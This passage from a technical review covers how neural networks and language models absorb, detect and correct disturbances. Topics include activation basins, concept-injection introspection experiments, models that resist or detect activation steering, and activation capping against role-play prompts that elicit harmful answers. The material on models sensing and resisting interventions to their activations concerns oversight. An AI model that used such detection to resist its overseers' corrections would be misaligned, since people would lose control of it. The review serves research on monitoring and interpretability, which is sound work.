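When a circle passed through two natural activations, the speed was low near each one and high between them. Finlayson and colleagues call the high-speed part a barrier between two basins. Pairs of synthetic activations usually had no barrier. Barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with a ROC-AUC of 0.938 to 0.996.

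Calling these regions "basins" slightly overstates what was measured. A low speed means that a few layers compress one region more than its surroundings, whereas every starting state in a Hopfield basin leads to the same end point. Some experiments also removed all context except the beginning-of-text marker. This isolates the MLPs, but in ordinary use attention also brings in information from other words.

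Basins may explain how steering works. A weak push leaves the activation in its original basin, where later layers reduce the effect, while a stronger push carries it over a barrier into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying along a direction associated with refusal. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the activation at the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and activations at later tokens also tended to fall in the refusal basin, possibly in part because the refusal was already in the model's context.

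The researchers tested the idea on a larger scale by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two languages. A fixed strength might leave one activation short of the Chinese basin and push another past it, so they adjusted the strength at each token to reach the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table gives the results for 10,000 tokens of general web text, excluding tokens that belong to no particular language.

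| How they chose the strength | Chinese tokens | Non-Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted vector | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength on other text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aiming for the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trying them | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than the best fixed strength did. The share of Chinese tokens rose by only about one percentage point on Wikipedia text, the source of the examples used to tune the fixed strength. The experiment shows that the low-speed points are useful targets, but Finlayson and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of adjusting the strength at each token. Some of the gain may therefore come from adjusting the strength at each token rather than from the choice of target.

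This account also explains why the same dynamics in later layers counteract a push that stops short of the barrier but stabilise the new state if the push carries the activations past it. In the same way, the five-unit network settles on the mirror image once three units are wrong.

### Recovery from corrupted prompts

In September 2026, Garg and Beck also traced how models recover from disturbances introduced through the prompt. Their main number-sequence model was a small, ten-layer, attention-only transformer. They patched activations from the clean run into the corrupted run at selected positions to find where the corruption mattered.

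At the first layer, replacing the activation at a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing one at a clean position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing activations at clean positions had the larger effect. Near the last layer, almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The same shift appeared in language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, although the depth at which it occurred varied with the task.

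This shift shows where the relevant information is, but it isn't specific to repair, because a transformer has to bring information to the final position to make any prediction. When the small model succeeded, its activation at that position stayed close to the clean version throughout the network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so there was little deviation to correct. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The measure was less reliable in the pretrained language models, where successes and failures often had similar values.

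No single layer's attention heads were essential. The small model was right 67% of the time with 30% of the numbers overwritten by zeros. When Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every available position, accuracy still averaged 65% across layers.

They also moved the final activation from its clean value to its corrupted value and measured how well the slope at the clean value predicted the change in the answer's logit. A quarter of the way along, the prediction error was about twice as large for failures as for successes. At the full distance, it was four to eight times as large, depending on the comparison.

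Garg and Beck attribute this to greater curvature in the failed cases. Simple curvature would make both errors grow with the square of the distance, so their ratio would stay constant. The rising ratio fits better with an abrupt change partway along, such as the edge of a plateau. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because a failure is defined as a case where the corruption changed the answer.

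The first-block classifier has an average ROC-AUC of 0.78. The 10% of prompts it rated riskiest accounted for 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of these flagged prompts failed. The test mixed light and heavy corruption, so some of the classifier's success may come from detecting how badly a prompt is damaged.

Garg and Beck replaced half of the numbers in the training sequences with zeros and finetuned the small model to predict the clean sequences. Before this finetuning, accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterward, it fell to 50% when 90% were corrupted. Accuracy on clean sequences barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%, but training with 90% of the numbers corrupted reduced it to 60%. Llama-3-8B also became more robust after similar training, although the gains depended on the task and the kind of damage.

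Recovery from a damaged prompt and recovery from a shifted activation both depend on later computation to limit the effect of an error. When a prompt is damaged, attention can gather the missing information from the intact words or numbers. In the plateau experiments, by contrast, the MLPs flatten the response to a shift at a single position, even with almost no context.

Recovering from corrupted input and resisting internal disturbance must also depend on partly different mechanisms. When Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLPs in GPT-2 Large, the plateaus disappeared, but Garg and Beck's small model has no MLPs and still recovered from corrupted input. Good performance on misspelled prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand internal damage.

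### Whether a passive pull counts as repair

The five-unit network has no fault detector, and its units follow the same rule whether the pattern is intact or corrupted. The layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied also oppose their neighbours even when nothing has gone wrong. Finlayson and colleagues compare the process to a dead trout in turbulent water, which can move upstream because of the shape and flexibility of its body.

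Later layers can't detect every error without a record of the intended state. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one ends in "very" and the other in "in". An experimenter runs the "very" prompt and, after the first layer, replaces the last activation with the one from the "in" prompt. The later layers then receive exactly the same input as in an ordinary run on the "in" prompt, so they can't restore "very". A control system that had stored the intended state elsewhere could detect the change.

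Engineers still use the term error correction for equally simple processes. For example, a sender can transmit each bit three times, and the receiver can take a majority vote. If 111 arrives as 110, the vote restores the 1, but if it arrives as 100, the vote gives the wrong answer. The receiver doesn't need to detect the error, and the method works only when errors are small. The same is true of an activation plateau when the disturbance stays within it, so "passive error correction" is a fair description. Calling it repair, in the way a thermostat corrects temperature, would imply a measured error and a set point, and the experiments have identified neither.

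Measuring an error isn't always clearly distinct from responding to a state. In the Hopfield network, each unit's total could count as a measure of its disagreement with the others. Researchers can make the distinction more precise by finding an internal signal that tracks the disturbance, clamping it to its normal value, and checking whether the correction stops while ordinary computation continues. Freezing the MLPs doesn't answer the question because it also disrupts their ordinary computation.

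Garg and Beck's pretrained models are a better candidate. A simple classifier could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the early layers onwards, so the activations contain a signal that something is wrong. Garg and Beck did not test whether the models use this signal. If clamping it to its clean value made the models worse at handling corrupted prompts but did not change their performance on clean ones, that would be evidence that the network measures the error it corrects.

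## Whether a model can detect and correct a disturbance in itself

A signal in the activations that something is wrong is only a first step towards repair. If an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at one token, later activations may carry information about the change. The model may also be able to report that something happened, identify the token or the kind of interference, and correct what it does next. A model can have one of these four abilities without the next.

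### Reporting an injected concept

A model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has access to its own activations, so its answers to questions about itself are weak evidence of such access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known pattern into a model's activations before questioning it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activations of the company's Claude models as they were about to answer requests such as "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words gave a vector for the concept of bread.

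In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, affirmed an injected thought, and only then named the right concept.

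Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these tests, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The timing of the model's report matters because the injected vector also pushes the model to write about the concept. In one trial with a vector for amphitheatres, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. By that point it could have inferred the injection from its own answer. When the report comes first, the model has written nothing from which to infer the injection, so the information must have travelled inside the network.

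Lindsey calls this requirement internality and adds three others. The report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and draw on an internal representation of that state. The last requirement excludes cases in which the state only makes related words more likely. A vector for bread, for example, makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it should make "yes" more likely. To check whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. This is indirect evidence for an internal representation, which Lindsey did not look for directly.

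The model still failed in most trials. When injected with a vector for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Success also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers showed signs of recognising the injected concept. This is a serious limit for self-repair, since a model would usually have to detect a fault without being asked about it.

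A model can also detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

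Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly without access to its content, then guesses a common, concrete word. If it detected injections by reading the concept, its wrong guesses should resemble the right answers. Even when it names the concept correctly, the vector may be pushing the output toward that word. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, correct naming dropped sharply but detection did not.

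The controls also cast doubt on some of the detections. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At a layer and strength where it mostly avoided this mistake, it still said 29% of the time that it felt it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the detection was real, but the raw rate includes a tendency to say yes to strange questions in this format.

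### A signal that fades before the answer

A model can also carry information about a disturbance while its output denies the disturbance. In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a fixed opening exchange while adding a concept vector in the middle third of its layers. They removed the vector before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The only remaining trace was in the stored activations of the opening exchange, which later tokens can access through attention.

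With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone who only sampled answers would have concluded that the model had not detected the injection. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but the last two or three layers sharply reduced it.

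Some of the information reached the output when the researchers added a document explaining how a transformer might access its earlier activations. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The effect of such prompts is hard to predict, however. Similar information helped Qwen2.5-72B but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The injection barely changed responses to control questions with obvious answers. It shifted responses to questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so it also affected answers unrelated to introspection. The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as finetuning of its weights, which suggests that it could not tell what kind of change had occurred.

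Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find that the model had information about the injected concept. With the best prompt, it correctly picked "programming" from a list of nine concepts 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it. The objection is hard to dismiss because stored activations shifted towards "death" could make the model more likely to choose that word without being aware of an injection.

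Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a mechanism that could explain why models often don't report disturbances they detect. In Gemma 3 27B, one group of features promotes the answer "no" by default. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond more strongly as the disturbance grows, and they suppress the first group. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on the same "no" features. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the many cases where the model correctly detected a disturbance but then guessed "apple".

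Models learn to tell injections from clean trials during the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms dropped to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Assistant training also seems to suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. The low detection rates in other experiments may therefore understate how much information about a disturbance the activations contain.

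### Finding the altered position

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) showed three small models a list of ten labelled words. They either added a concept vector at one word or changed nothing, and asked for the label of the altered position or "none". With ten possible locations, a model is less likely to answer correctly by luck or through a general tendency to say yes. They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, so the model had no earlier output to consult and they needed no second model as a judge. The table averages results over six kinds of label.

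| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing uniformly among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The results varied widely around the averages, though. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the clean prompts.

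Reporting an injection and locating it depend on different attention heads. The researchers searched the middle layers for a set of 32 "gate heads", whose outputs control whether the model gives a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it gives. In Gemma, patching the gate heads back to their clean values raised the share of "none" answers after an injection from 23.8% to 80.7%. The share was still 73.7% when the router heads carried the outputs of an injected run, so the model usually answered "none" even though the location was available inside the network.

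Zou and colleagues then combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. Gemma named the position from the router heads' run in 40.1% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 4.9%.

A model can also report a disturbance but give the wrong location. Llama named a position in 74.7% of injected trials but the right one in only 44.3%. Even when the answer is correct, the activation stays altered, since the task doesn't require the model to undo the change.

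The disturbances were large, and the test conditions were favourable to the models. Each injected vector was three to six times as long as the activation it was added to. In Llama and Gemma, the researchers added it right after the first layer, where changing the activations is still close to changing the input. They also drew the test concepts from the 300 that each model had located best in an earlier screening of its English vocabulary. The results therefore show what these models can do under good conditions, but are little guide to how often they would locate an ordinary fault.

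### An injection or merely something odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) argues that the experiments published up to then did not establish introspection in a strong sense, for which it sets two conditions. First, the model must use information about its internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone, which the paper calls privileged access. Second, the model's report must come from a representation *about* those states, rather than from ordinary processing that happens to produce the right words.

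One popular type of experiment fails the first condition. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label more. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and it matched or beat the model. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

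Concept injection meets this condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But it can't distinguish "someone changed my activations" from "my state is unusual", because both are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept and to mention it in every response. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection on 10.9% of the real injection trials, 48.5% of the obsession trials, and none of the clean trials.

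They then offered three answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with a conversational version of the prompt:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported interference on 78% of the injection trials, compared with 34% of the clean ones. But its answers split almost evenly between the two kinds of interference, so they hardly indicated which had occurred. With the other version of the prompt, its answers were close to chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

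The test may be somewhat unfair to the models. The instruction to be obsessed was visible to them, so a model could have identified it just by reading, yet Llama still answered "nothing" 55% of the time. Some of the failure must therefore come from trouble with the question, and that trouble would also hide any internal signal the model had.

Zou and colleagues designed their task partly in response to such objections. A general push towards "yes" can't pick the right position out of ten. When they replaced a listed word with the concept word, without any injection, the models named that position at most about 10% of the time, so the models weren't just looking for a word that didn't belong. Random vectors of the same length produced no more position reports than clean prompts did, with accuracies of 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against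 a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large change.

The comparison with random vectors is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected concept vectors that were easy to locate but did not select the random ones in the same way. Other experiments had similar results, however. In Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were much longer than the usual concept vectors, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The models seem to be much more sensitive to patterns that resemble concepts than to other disturbances.

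That conclusion is compatible with the results of Singh and colleagues. Zou and colleagues didn't try a prompt telling the model to talk constantly about apples, and Singh and colleagues didn't ask for a location. Such a prompt presumably also produces a strong, out-of-place apple pattern in the activations, so a detector for such patterns would respond to the prompt and to the injection, but not to random noise.

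The rest of the dispute is over what should be called introspection. Zou and colleagues accept anomaly detection as a possible first stage of it, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as such. They give the example of a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes, and argue that calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Many thermostats have used such a strip as their sensor, so a simple signal may also be enough for repair, provided that it tracks the fault and something acts on it.

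### From detecting to correcting

A model that detects a disturbance may not resist it. Rivera and Africa finetuned a Qwen model to recognise steering, and Singh and colleagues report that it did so 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. Zou and colleagues cite the same work as showing that a steered model can detect the steering and still comply.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error correction, because the model checks what it wrote against an earlier internal state. Lindsey forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the forced answer, the model more often claimed to have meant it. Injecting the vector afterwards had no such effect.

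The model's answer therefore depends partly on whether the word fits what its earlier activations favoured, much as a thermostat compares the temperature with a set point. But an experimenter can alter those activations, and the model then accepts the error. The model also made this comparison only when asked.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for unprompted correction during generation. They asked five models to explain how to do various things and steered each answer by adding the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to the model's activations at every token. Another language model scored the answers out of 100 and counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right". The researchers set the steering strength separately for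 each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards the topic of body positions while answering a question about how to calculate probability. Its first attempt discussed standing, sitting and lying, and scored 0. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability instead. This second attempt scored 75, despite a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

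Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In about half of these, or 3.8% of all steered answers, the last attempt scored higher than the first. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, showed this resistance less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials across the models, so the steering caused the restarts. The method would miss a model that drifted back to the topic without comment.

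### What triggers a restart

Steering changes the activations, but it also fills the answer with off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues separated the two with a prefilling control. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and presented them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model started over 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. With steering on, the model started over only 2% to 3% of the time on the same questions, with a success rate of about 50%. (This is below the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, which excluded answers that corrected themselves early.)

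Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering itself makes a successful correction less likely. What happens after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still pushing the model off topic at every token. The new on-topic text might keep the answer on course simply by being there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this in 447 episodes with a matched-prefix control, and scored the relevance of the text that followed:

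| Text produced under steering | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic prefix written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The prefix was as long as the text after the correction. It raised the score by about 22 points, while the natural correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from an internal mechanism or from the wording, since "I made a mistake" followed by a fresh start may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text.

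Selection could also explain some of it. The researchers count an episode as steering resistance only if the later attempt improves, so if all 447 episodes met that definition, their texts were already known to contain an improvement. The continuations of the prefixes were not screened in this way.

The researchers also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They paired each question either with its own unsteered answer or with the answer to another question, and found 26 features that responded differently to the two kinds of pair. Clamping all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Clamping randomly chosen features that were equally active didn't reduce successful corrections, and the effect of the 26 features persisted on 20 new questions.

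This is causal evidence that the features contribute to restarts, though three-quarters of the restarts still occurred without them. The features don't form a simple off-topic detector. About half were at least as active when the answer was on topic, and clamping only these reduced successful corrections about as much as clamping only the rest. The search for the features used ordinary text with no steering, so they may respond to a mismatch between question and answer rather than to a change in the activations.

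Adding a sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers in which it started over rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that led to an improvement stayed about the same. This kind of resistance may also counteract useful interventions, because a model has no way to distinguish helpful changes to its activations from harmful ones.

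Training had a similar effect on a smaller model. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, using only the correction as the training target. The more of these examples they included, the more often the model restarted its answer when steered, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed. They tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training, so other methods might do better.

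### Monitoring, reading or learned phrases

The best explanation for why the model starts over is that it reads its own text. This accounts for the prefilling result without assuming that the model has any access to the steering. It also fits the fact that the model did not start over in unsteered answers, which stayed on topic.

Learned phrases probably explain part of the rest. Both the extra sentence in the prompt and the finetuning produced many more restarts without making each one more effective. A phrase such as "let me try again" can also help without any insight into the error. First attempts under steering tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so a model that abandons a derailed answer and starts again will sometimes do better by chance. But learned phrases can't be the full explanation, because something has to make them appear in derailed answers and not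 in good ones.

The main evidence for internal monitoring is the half of the improvement after a correction that remains unexplained. The activity of the 26 features adds a little support because it begins to change before the restart appears in the text. But off-topic words have already appeared by then, so the features could be responding to those words. Concept injection experiments show that some models can detect a change in their activations before it affects their words, but nobody has yet shown that steering resistance uses this ability.

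Reversing the prefilling control would test the link. An experimenter could start the answer with good on-topic text, switch on the steering, and look for restarts before the first off-topic word. The model could not be making those restarts in response to reading its own off-topic text. If clamping the features that signal an injection then removed the early restarts but left ordinary corrections of written mistakes intact, that would be strong evidence that the model uses an internal signal to correct itself.

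## What separates a control loop from a monitor

A monitor becomes part of a control loop when its reading affects what the system does next, whether it is an outside device or some of the model's own neurons. Three questions help to place a particular design:

1. Does the diagnostic read the live state, meaning the state of the run in progress?
2. Does its reading change the computation in time to affect the result?
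3. Does ordinary function depend on it, even when nothing has gone wrong?

To check that a diagnostic reads the live state, an experimenter disturbs the state and sees whether the reading changes too. To check that the reading matters, the experimenter replaces the live corrections with corrections recorded during a different run. If the system does equally well, the live reading made no difference. To check whether an undisturbed system depends on the reading, the experimenter holds the correction at its average value. Switching the correction off is a less precise test, because the system may need a constant correction but not the reading that adjusts it.

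| Grade | Reads live state | Acts in time | Needed for ordinary function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External report | Yes | No | No | A classifier flags risky prompts for a person to check |
| Triggered fix | Yes | Yes, after a fault | No | A program repeats a calculation when two copies disagree |
| Essential loop | Yes | Yes, constantly | Yes | A self-balancing scooter corrects its tilt |

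The scooter falls over without its tilt sensor, even on a flat floor with nobody pushing it. Some designs fall between a triggered fix and an essential loop, because they act constantly but the system still works without them.

### Catching hardware errors

Radiation, voltage noise and ageing parts occasionally flip a bit in a computer, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The damage depends on which bit flips. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768.

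In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), researchers flipped single bits while three language models were running. One model, Phi, normally answered 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.79% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit, but stayed above 80% for every other bit. Flips in the last three or four layers did more harm than flips in earlier layers, since few layers remained to dampen the error.

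Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of several small models. At low error rates, the damaged answers were mostly fluent but illogical. As the rate rose, the models mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually produced nonsense. On coding tasks, every damaged answer was nonsense once the rate exceeded one flipped bit per billion. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so that rate means about 112 flips.

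One way to catch such errors is to compute something twice. *Not All Errors Are Equal* describes a check in which a model generates the first token of its answer twice, reusing the stored activations of the prompt, and starts again if the two tokens differ. The check caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by only 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored activations, so both attempts produced the same wrong token.

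A checksum can detect an error without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6), which gives 17 and 39. Adding the two rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the column gives 56, which is also 17 + 39. If a bit flips during the layer's multiplication and turns the 39 into 71, the outputs add up to 88 instead of 56, which reveals the fault. One study applied this check to the layers most sensitive to errors. It covered less than a third of the multiplications but prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss.

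Both methods are triggered fixes, and *LM-Fix* (2025) is another. It detects up to 99% of single flipped bits and can reconstruct up to 50 damaged weights per layer without reloading the model. All three slow a healthy run slightly but do not otherwise change it.

### Limits on the range of activations

A range limit corrects an error without recomputing anything. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, ran a fifth of the training data through each of eight image networks and recorded the largest activation in each layer. Their tool, Ranger, then lowers any activation above its layer's maximum to that maximum.

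Where Ranger applies its limits affects how much of an error it removes. Suppose one layer's activations never exceed 10, the next layer's never exceed 1,000, and a flipped bit in an operation between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If Ranger checks only the second layer, the value becomes 1,000. If it also applies the first layer's limit to that operation, the value becomes 10. That is still wrong, but an error of 8 is usually small enough for the rest of the network to correct passively.

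In one test, a flipped bit changed a driving model's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the same fault produced 156.91°. Across six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that led to a wrong answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two driving models, it reduced the share that caused a large steering error from 23.76% to 2.49%. Ranger increased computation by an average of 0.53%. The tests left out faults in the last layer, where a limit helps little because the values feed directly into the answer.

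Ranger reads the live activations and acts before the next operation, but on undamaged runs the networks were just as accurate without it, except for one that gained 0.004 percentage points with it. In another network, healthy activations exceeded Ranger's limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases.

Later researchers changed the correction and where it is applied. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version that sets an out-of-range activation to zero instead of to the limit. *Global Clipper* (2024) extends range limits to the linear layers inside the attention blocks of transformers that detect objects in images. Neither change helps with an error that stays within the normal range, such as a 2 that becomes a 9.

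### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Range limits can also apply to a direction in activation space that affects a model's behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open language models answer questions both normally and in the roles of 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. They subtracted the average activation during full role-play from the average during normal answers to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. How far an activation extends in that direction (its projection) indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual persona.

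The projection can serve as a monitor. Its value in one turn of a conversation correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model gave harmful answers in the next turn.

Lu and colleagues then used the same measurement for control. Their method, activation capping, keeps the projection from falling below a minimum, τ:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and h·v is the projection. If the projection is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 × v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula adds nothing. Activation capping is therefore a clamp that acts only along v, and only when the projection is below the minimum.

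The minimum was the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 sample answers, which is close to the average for the model's normal persona. It probably acts quite often in ordinary conversations, whereas healthy activations almost never reach Ranger's limits. It had to act in several layers at once to have a useful effect, and it worked best in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

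The test prompts told the models to play characters who would comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. The cap regulates the models but isn't essential to them, since they perform about as well on ordinary tasks without it.

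A controller can read the live state correctly and still have the wrong set point. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) calculates a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average normal state was below the minimum that Lu and colleagues set using English. The cap would therefore push the model away from its normal state in all of them, and generally furthest in the languages with the least text online.

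Yoo and colleagues did not test how this push would change the answers. It might help, since it moves the model towards the English assistant persona, and models are easier to prompt into harmful answers in languages with less training text. Even if the push helps, it is a calibration error because the model's designers never intended it.

### Correcting towards normal states

A range limit checks each number separately, so it misses a state in which every number is normal but the combination is not. A different team, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, designed a controller that considers the whole state. It adds a correction, u(t), to the state entering each layer:

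x(t+1) = F(x(t) + u(t))

Here x(t) is the state entering layer t, and F is that layer's computation. In an ordinary network, u is always zero.

Nobody knows the correct internal state for a new image, so the controller needs a different set point. Chen, Li and Zhang assume that normal states lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. At each layer they use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They train it on clean images, so its output E(x) for a state x approximates the nearest point on the surface. The distance between x and E(x) measures how abnormal the state is.

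The controller chooses the corrections that minimise the sum of this cost over all layers:

½ × (distance of x + u from the surface)² + ½ × c × (length of u)²

The constant c penalizes large corrections. In a single layer where the surface is a straight line and the state is a distance d away, a correction of size u towards the line has a total penalty of ½(d − u)² + ½cu². This is smallest when u = d/(1 + c), which leaves a distance of αd, where α = c/(1 + c). With c = 1, each correction halves the distance. In the experiments c was 0.001, so such a correction would remove about 99.9% of the distance.

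The guarantee depends on splitting the original disturbance into a part that points away from the surface and a part that runs along it. If each layer only rotates or reflects the state, then after t layers

error² = α²ᵗ × (part away from the surface)² + (part along the surface)²

Suppose the surface is the horizontal axis and a disturbance moves the state from its normal position, (3, 0), to (4, 2). With c = 1, two corrections reduce the height from 2 to 0.5 but leave the horizontal position at 4. The controller can't correct the horizontal error because (4, 0) is also a normal state. Later layers have the same limit when an experimenter patches in an activation from another prompt.

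Most layers also stretch the state, so the formula becomes an upper bound that grows with the amount of stretching. For nonlinear layers, the bound has an extra term proportional to the square of the disturbance, and it holds only if the disturbance is small enough.

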